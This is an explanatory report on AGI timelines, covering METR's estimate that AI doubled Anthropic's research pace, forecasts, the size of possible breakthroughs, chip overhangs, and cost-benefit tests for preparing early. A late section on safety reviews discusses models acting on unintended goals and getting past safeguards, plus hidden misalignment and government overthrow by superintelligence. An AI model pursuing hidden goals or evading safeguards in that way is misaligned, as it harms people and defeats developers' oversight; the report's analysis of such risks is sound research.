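All these estimates are based on a period when people did the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) gave the most detailed outside account yet of how much that has changed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

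The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

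The estimate depends heavily on the method used. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Readers cannot resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

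If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold, because research only improves algorithms, while progress also comes from more training compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If algorithms and compute each normally contribute half of the progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while compute grows as before, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

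Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, output grows with the square root of labour if the compute for experiments stays the same:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the output then requires nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the figure to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate and so cannot confirm it, but the staff reports are at least broadly consistent with it.

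However, METR (2026) noted in a February review of its experiments with programmers that people's estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable. In the early 2025 study that Bouchard cites, AI slowed programmers down. Those who also took part in a later study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain could be larger, because programmers who benefited most from AI may have stayed out of the later study or withheld the tasks where it helped them most.

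Other measurements fall between these extremes. Participants in a May survey by METR (2026) said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest answers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that, if the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what researchers got done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

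Google DeepMind reports a similar change. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next models, although it often refers to AI that improves itself without people. The coverage doesn't give a measure of how much the systems help, so the statement confirms the direction of METR's finding but not its size.

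### Whether faster research brings breakthroughs sooner

METR measured how quickly a company improves the kind of model it already builds. Finding a missing breakthrough is a different problem, because researchers may not know what they are looking for.

Some of the best evidence that AI can supply new ideas comes from outside machine learning. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. According to the paper, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The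 three researchers checked, simplified and clarified them.

This is closer to inventing a new way of learning than proving a theorem is, because the model had to come up with a method. But as with the year's theorems, the researchers had a precise goal and could prove the result met it, which nobody can do for a new paradigm.

In the model of random arrivals, the chance of AGI within five years depends heavily on whether AI can still speed up the search for a breakthrough. If breakthroughs respond to labour in the same way as the improvements in Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour would raise their rate by a factor of √10, from 0.2 a year to about 0.63. With the two-year delay, the planner's chance of AGI within five years would rise from 27% to 65%. If breakthroughs depend instead on rare insights or on large experiments that AI cannot speed up, the chance stays close to 27%.

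AI agents can already write the code for an experiment, run it on small models and try many variations, so they should at least shorten the search through ideas researchers already have. They are less likely to speed up the final tests on very large models, because those depend on chips and time.

### Current forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have attracted particular attention, and the press has sometimes misreported them. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, had warned in January that news articles on the subject contained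 substantial errors.

The group's own forecasts have moved earlier throughout 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his dates slightly earlier again in August. He then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

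METR's report changed Kokotajlo's forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is a higher standard than AGI, because such a system would have to beat top experts at virtually every task.

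The group's straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and its extrapolation from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Its detailed model, restricted to cases that matched METR's findings, gave February 2027. But in August this model had badly underestimated how much progress would accelerate by November, giving less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The group had not worked out what caused the error, and selecting the matching cases afterwards does not fix it.

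Other recent forecasts vary widely. Those below come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Sarma and colleagues, and three pieces by Patel (2026): *Paul Christiano*, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than people at almost everything.

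| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nothing slows down |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
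| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Even chance by 2047 |

Legg's forecast is for the milestone closest to AGI as defined here, and he expects it sooner than the two to three years that his co-founder, Demis Hassabis, gave in October. Patel has argued for the last year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful as a result. He still thinks so, but no longer expects this to delay superintelligence beyond 2030.

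The survey result is the most out of date. Researchers answered it before the first reasoning models existed, but their median forecast had already moved 13 years closer in a single year, and their median for the full automation of labour had moved 48 years closer. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved closer, and most now centre on the 2030s. They take this agreement as a sign that the shift is real, but warn that the field has no track record of AGI forecasts against which to check any of these methods.

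The forecasts revised in November 2026 agree partly because they share a source, METR's mostly redacted report. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their revision. Treating each new forecast as separate evidence would count that report several times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

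Most of the shortest forecasts do not add time for a missing breakthrough because they assume that AI will first take over AI research and then find whatever is missing. Kokotajlo told Patel that weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once that happened. Erdil gives only a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone would accelerate progress that much over the next three years.

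Kokotajlo's argument works only if AI can take over research without continual learning. A research programme lasts for months, and a human scientist learns from each failed experiment what to try next. If good notes can replace that kind of learning, automated researchers could look for a way to achieve continual learning themselves, and the wait might be short. Otherwise, people will have to make that breakthrough first, with whatever help present systems can give.

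## How large and sudden its effect might be

The discovery of a missing method could go almost unnoticed for years, or it could turn an obscure research project into AGI within months. The outcome depends largely on how much the new method improves on the old one and how long developers take to turn a first useful version into a very good one. Researchers have measured how much earlier methods improved on their predecessors, but they disagree sharply about how quickly a future one would mature.

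### Measuring an advance in compute

Researchers often state the size of an advance as a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it by asking how much compute two methods need for the same performance. Suppose that training a model to a certain loss takes 10^25 calculations with the old method and 2 × 10^24 with the new one:

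gain = 10^25 / (2 × 10^24) = 5

The developer can now train an equally good model with a fifth of the compute, or use the full amount to train a better one.

One can also express the gain as years of ordinary progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a gain of f equals log₁₀(f) years. A gain of 5 equals about eight months, and a gain of 1,000 equals three years.

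According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute. That is roughly a year of progress, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. The advantage has probably grown since then, because developers kept improving and scaling reasoning training while models without it fell years behind. Early measurements can therefore greatly understate a method's eventual effect.

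Compute-equivalent gain is not a useful measure when the old method could never have produced the result. For example, if no amount of pretraining would let an LLM learn lasting skills during use, a method that did would have an infinite gain, even if it were a minor change to the training code. The measure is most informative for advances that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities.

### Advantages that grow with scale

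An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gives 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

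That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time. When the researchers trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. They put it at 77-fold for the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, and at 352-fold for those of 2023. Correcting the balance between model size and data, as the Chinchilla researchers did, added a factor of 3.7, and the smaller improvements together added 2.6:

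352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Nearly all the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Because the gains multiply, their shares are most fairly measured on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. Both changes helped large models far more than small ones.

The large figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTMs in these experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, about 100,000 times fewer than the models of 2023. It also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which the experiments did not test. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage in 2023.

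If future breakthroughs behave the same way, later discoveries could have larger immediate effects. A developer who first used the transformer in 2023, with that year's compute, would have gained about 350-fold at once, or two and a half years of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this point but adds that more compute makes such methods easier to find. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. A method with a huge advantage at present scales is therefore less likely to remain undiscovered for long, at least if researchers are trying methods of that kind.

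### Chips waiting for a better method

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips large enough for developers to run a new method at great scale as soon as they find it. Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its count exceeded 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running all these chips would take more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

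The world's stock had tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports, so companies must have added about 10 million H100 equivalents that year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026 and few old chips went out of use, the stock at the end of the year would be about

15 million + 2.5 × 10 million = 40 million

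Single sites have grown even faster. The largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would reach about 1.3 million H100s by December 2026.

How much an overhang matters depends on how many chips one copy of the new system needs. The figures below come from simple division and assume that the system works at human speed.

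| H100 equivalents per copy | Copies on one site with 1 million | Copies on all 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 40 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 |

In the first row, one company could add the equivalent of a large city's workforce as soon as training finished. In the last row, AGI would exist but be scarcer than brain surgeons.

The inventors would not control all these chips. The leading AI companies use less than half of them, and nearly all the chips are already in use for other work. A company with AGI could probably outbid many existing users, but it would have to find the money and sign contracts first. A very different method might also run poorly on chips designed for today's networks.

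AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that spare hardware can amplify a sudden improvement in software but does not create one. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines at once, but the effect is small because those machines already run a slightly worse one. Similarly, abundant chips will not produce a jump if AGI replaces AI systems that were nearly as good.

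### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Bouchard's seven-year claim, expects such an improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a new kind of AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a world that looks much like today's.

He starts from the belief that LLMs will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. He does not defend this in the essay, but he thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text and so are naturally limited to roughly what humans already know. His test is whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

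Byrnes argues that a better way of learning must exist, because the brain uses one. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design also has to be fairly simple, since people have only about 25,000 genes, which must describe the rest of the body too. Yet people with this one design took up farming, doing science and building rockets, none of which their ancestors had evolved to do. Byrnes calls the part that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

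He expects this method to need very little compute. His guess is that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level system at human speed, and that training one would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so the new system would take 2 × 10^22. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, 1,000 of them would finish in

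2 × 10^22 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 50,000 seconds

This is about 14 hours. Another participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* priced 3 × 10^23 calculations at $200,000, so this training run would cost about $13,000. Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it once they knew the method.

Finally, he expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Sixty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months. *AI 2027* assumed that the same step would take millions of person-years. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, which had to progress from random moves to the level of a good player but then needed little further research to surpass everyone. A system that reached human level this way could also have a larger network, run faster and make copies of itself.

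Byrnes guesses that the new method would go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in zero to two years. At the short end, a single training run could make that whole transition within a week. His estimate does not depend on AI speeding up AI research, though he thinks that could shorten the period further.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so it is less certain than the one before it. The brain shows that some physical system can learn more efficiently than an LLM, but not that researchers will understand the method all at once, or that a first version on computer chips will be as efficient as the brain. Byrnes's estimate of the required compute comes from his own ideas about how the brain works, which nobody has confirmed by building such a system.

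One of his examples is also out of date. To explain why a simple idea might remain undiscovered for a long time, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in November 2026. LLMs can evidently go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, so the limit he describes is at least much higher than his essay implies. His company test remains a harder one, because a business can't be checked the way a proof can.

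### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in a technology by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. In 2007, for example, the best chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. When AI Impacts wrote about this, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all the technologies it had examined. Its survey was unfinished, and it knew of several other likely cases, but it concluded that such jumps were rare.

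With effective compute growing tenfold a year, an advance would need a compute-equivalent gain of 10^10, or ten billion, to equal ten years of AI progress. The transformer's estimated gain at the scale of 2023 is far smaller, at 352. Ten-year jumps are rare, but an advance worth two or three years of progress could still leave governments and rival companies badly prepared.

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that someone could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. In response to the idea that intelligence has a simple core, AI Impacts notes that people have invented many simple things and few caused a jump. It would want strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps before expecting one from AGI. Byrnes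 offers the brain as evidence for the first claim, but little beyond a handful of examples for the second.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also called sudden large advances rare but did not rule them out. It noted that developers have to tune new methods and integrate them into existing systems. Reasoning training fits this description, because the growing contribution described in the 2026 edition came months after the first reasoning models appeared.

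### When a small advance removes the last obstacle

Even a modest advance can have an abrupt effect if it supplies the only ability that AI still lacks. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work in one day. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 11 days. If a new method then lets AI do the rest in a tenth of a day, the project takes 1.1 days. Automating the last tenth of the work makes the project ten times faster, about the same speed-up as automating the first nine tenths.

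AI Impacts discusses a related argument that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, so by the time it can, it will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts replies that people can usually work alongside an incomplete machine and get many of the benefits early. The example supports both sides, because people had already cut the project from 100 days to 11 before the final advance.

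The lack of continual learning could be this kind of obstacle for long projects. If so, a new training stage that gives existing LLMs this ability might change the economy faster than its compute-equivalent gain suggests, and companies could run it immediately on the chips that already serve their models.

### Whether a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that people will build a weak version of any new method before a strong one, will probably combine it with LLMs, and will first make it work with huge amounts of compute. Greenblatt expects someone with a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

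Greenblatt illustrates the likely pace with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. He measures skill in standard deviations (SD), a unit of how far a player is from the average. A skilled player might be 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 SD above it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds g SD, covering the difference of 5.5 SD requires compute to grow by a factor of

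10^(5.5 / g)

AlphaGo Zero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations (SD) for each tenfold increase in compute. At 3 SD per tenfold increase, a gain of about 5.5 SD requires about 70 times the compute, and Greenblatt gives a range of 30 to 300 times. For AI at the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. The same gain would then require roughly 40,000 times the compute, which would take between four and five years if compute grew tenfold a year.

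These figures show why the number of chips the first working version uses matters. If that version already fills the largest data centre, developers will have to wait for new chips and better algorithms. If it runs on 100 chips, they could multiply its compute by 1,000 within days by renting 100,000. Byrnes expects the second case, while Greenblatt expects the first because companies try promising ideas at large scale long before they make them efficient.

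Byrnes answers that weak versions will exist but nobody will find them impressive. He argues that a new method will attract attention only when it can do something LLMs cannot, and he thinks it will be nearly finished by that point. He also challenges his critics to name what would then hold it back for years. Greenblatt's answer is inefficiency, since the first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain, and he doubts that the neuroscience literature would let researchers close that gap quickly.

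They also disagree about combining the new method with imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could give a brain-like system far more human text than any person reads, which would make it useful sooner and its progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks this would hinder learning, because a person can learn from a confusing statement by asking what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate would start repeating it. This objection is reasonable against copying what people say but weaker against predicting it, and Byrnes accepts that prediction helps people learn. Developers could presumably train the new system to predict human text without making it imitate that text.

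Another participant argued that evolution improves a design through small changes that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm consists of 20 innovations, each should have helped on its own, and AI researchers might find them over many years. Someone else replied that engineers copying the parts of a modern steam engine might have nothing that works until they add the last one, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually. Which comparison fits depends on whether researchers copy the brain or discover its methods independently.

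Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme version, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about 10% to a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to such an advance at some point before very advanced superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with a 400-fold gain in effective compute, which is 20-fold a year rather than the tenfold used above. These are personal judgements from 2025, but Greenblatt takes large jumps seriously even though he rejects Byrnes's main scenario.

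### What the history of LLMs suggests about a successor

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes returns to the question of how much research a new method needs after it first works. He separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from better data, better use of chips and other changes, and estimates that the core improvements, excluding the transformer itself, increased training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026.

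He checks this against nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a reduction of roughly 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

If this is right, researchers got close to the best version of the transformer quite early, and most of the later gains came from elsewhere. Byrnes thinks researchers would get close to the best version of a brain-like method even faster, because it would not depend on a carefully prepared collection of text and its training runs would be cheap enough to test many ideas in a short time.

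The factors in the breakdown are his guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total. Readers of an earlier draft pointed out improvements he had missed, and he raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 to 10. He also calls the comparison with LLMs weak evidence. The categories he sets aside include much of the work that made LLMs useful, such as human feedback, reasoning training and tools. GPT-2 and GPT-5 are both transformers, but GPT-5 came after six more years of such work and used far more compute. A successor could do without such work only if it could learn most skills by itself, which is the point in dispute.

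### Who could build it and who would notice

The evidence favours a gradual transition if the missing step is an addition to LLMs or needs a large cluster at first. It does not rule out the sudden transition Byrnes describes, because no one has built the kind of system he has in mind. Outsiders would see far more in some of these three cases than in others.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public map of 86 sites, covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Knowing where a site is also doesn't reveal what its owner is training there. The hardware overhang makes watching for new sites even less informative, because a company that already has enough chips can try a new method without building anything.

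A method that needs vast compute at first may not need it for long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its two analyses give reductions of 16-fold and 60-fold a year, and its overall guess for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a system that took 100,000 chips to train would take 5,000 a year later and 250 the year after that. A few companies might have such a system to themselves for only a year or two before many others could train one.

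The warning times below are rough judgements of the time between the first public sign that the method works and AGI. A company that kept its results secret could shorten any of them.

| Case | Who could build it | How visible it would be | How much warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An addition to present models | The leading LLM companies first, then others that can modify a strong model | Fairly visible in products and test scores, though a company might use it internally for months before release | Months to about two years, with a possible jump in usefulness if it supplies the last missing ability |
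| A new method that needs vast compute | A few companies and governments with very large clusters | The data centres would be visible, but not what runs in them, and early small tests might look modest | Probably one to several years, or less if the developer already has enough chips |
| A new method that needs little compute | Possibly tens of thousands of groups, once they know the method | Barely visible, with perhaps a few papers and small demonstrations that most experts ignore | Zero to two years on Byrnes's guess, and possibly no useful warning |

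## Whether to prepare before the answer is known

If AGI might arrive with little warning, planners have to decide how much to do before they know whether a breakthrough is missing. Steven Byrnes thinks they should start immediately, although his median date for AGI is later than 2032. Yarrow Bouchard, who puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, does not argue against preparing and thinks someone could make a case for starting now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away.

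### Byrnes's case for contingency planning

Byrnes thinks many people refuse to prepare for a danger because it might not happen. He compares them to someone who leaves a space heater next to the curtains because it isn't certain to burn the house down. He calls it "dumb" to act on a slight chance of an enormous outcome, as in Pascal's wager, but he thinks this opposite mistake is worse.

A threat therefore doesn't have to be certain to justify work against it. Byrnes suggests that a 10% chance is enough, or even 1%, and in some circumstances less. Nobody can be sure that any terrorist is trying to get a nuclear weapon now, let alone that one would succeed, but it still makes sense to pay people to prevent it. Byrnes also objects to dismissing a risk as "hypothetical", because a hypothesis can be true or false. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely should say "unlikely", so that others can ask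 how unlikely and why.

Byrnes rejects the rule that preparation should start when the time needed equals the time left. Under that rule, if the preparations take seven years and AGI is 20 years away, a planner can wait for 13. Byrnes objects that nobody will know either number until it is too late. He also suspects that people who think they follow the rule are really waiting until AGI feels imminent.

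Byrnes's example is Yann LeCun's 2022 plan for a new kind of AI. Few people felt any urgency when LeCun published it, but Byrnes wrote a response arguing that it didn't solve the alignment problem, which is how to reliably make the system's goals match what people want. He says he is arguably the only person working on that problem for LeCun's plan. If the plan leads to AGI, this work will have started years before most people saw a need for it, but if it doesn't, some of the work will have been for the wrong system.

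Planners who know neither number could start too early as well as too late, so Byrnes's argument for starting now also needs the claim that being late would be worse than being early. That is plausible for preparations that take few resources and much less obvious for those that take many, so planners have to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each one.

### A test for each preparation

A preparation is worth making if

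p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives in the period the plan covers, and L is the average loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared. s is the share of that loss that preparing would avert, and C is the cost of preparing.

For p, a sceptic might use 8%, Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate for AGI by 2036. Suppose a government is considering a team to test advanced AI systems, at a total cost of $200 million. Suppose also that AGI would cause an average loss of $1 trillion if nobody had prepared, which is a little under 1% of what the world produces in a year, and that the team would avert 0.5% of it, or $5 billion. These last three figures are only placeholders. The expected benefit is

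0.08 × $1 trillion × 0.005 = $400 million

This is twice the cost, so even the sceptic should pay for the team. With Bouchard's probability, the benefit would be less than $5 million, and the team would be a waste of money. The break-even probability is C/(L × s), or 4%. If an equally useful team cost $5 million, it would break even at 0.1%. The break-even probability varies between preparatory measures, so Byrnes's 10% and 1% could both be right for different measures.

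The result depends as much on s as on p. If the team averted 0.1% of the loss instead of 0.5%, its expected benefit would fall to $80 million, well below its cost. So people who agree that AGI is likely can still disagree about whether a particular preparation would help.

### How lead time changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes the team is useful from its first day. Suppose instead that the team takes four years to build, and that AGI has an equal 0.8% chance of arriving in each of the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036. If the government starts now, the team will be ready for the last six years, which have a combined chance of 4.8%, so its expected benefit falls from $400 million to $240 million. If the government waits three years before starting, the benefit falls to $120 million.

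| Lead time | Expected benefit if work starts now | Expected benefit if work starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $360 million | $240 million |
| 4 years | $240 million | $120 million |
| 7 years | $120 million | None by 2036 |

At a cost of $200 million, the one-year preparation is worthwhile whether it starts now or later, but the four-year one only if it starts now. The seven-year one is not worthwhile even if it starts now, partly because the calculation excludes everything after 2036. Counting later years might make it worthwhile.

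Waiting can still be the better choice if a reliable warning will come. Suppose the government could count on one year's notice of AGI. It could put off the one-year preparation until then and would pay for it in only 8% of cases, which would cut the expected cost from $200 million to $16 million. The four-year preparation would have to start three years before that notice arrived.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

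Some of the reassurance about present AI systems rests on their limited capabilities, and a breakthrough would remove it. In October 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called Anthropic's own report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

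Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited ability of older models.

A model can cause a catastrophe of this kind only if it is able to, acts on a harmful goal, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose the chance that it is able is 1%, the chance that an able model would try is 10%, and the chance that the safeguards would then fail is 50%:

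0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If a new method raised the first figure to 90%, the risk would rise to 4.5%, 90 times as high as before, even though the model's goals and the company's safeguards were no worse.

A breakthrough would probably weaken the other two protections as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That experience would be a poorer guide to a model trained in a new way. Continual learning would cause a particular problem, because the model's weights would keep changing after pre-release tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment is limited because capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and a new method could change them suddenly without any increase in scale.

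The limits of present models are also becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

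METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts with access to private data can be unsure whether a warning has already come, a government that plans to wait for one should not count on recognising it in time.

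### Why early AGI can deserve extra attention

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that dividing effort in proportion to probability could give early scenarios too little. Under such a division, 8% of effort would go to AGI by 2036 and the rest to later dates. But one more researcher today matters more if AGI comes early, because today's researchers will then have done much of the work that anyone ever does to make it safe. If it comes late, many people will have had decades to do that work, and an extra researcher now will hardly matter.

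Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to that chance. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year helps the smaller effort ten times as much.

He compared work aimed at AGI within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AGI 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

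value of S / value of L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

In this formula, p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total amount of work that the problem would receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates of the three ratios. With their median answers, the result is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

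An extra unit of work on early AGI was therefore about three times as valuable, even though the typical researcher thought early AGI was less than a quarter as likely.

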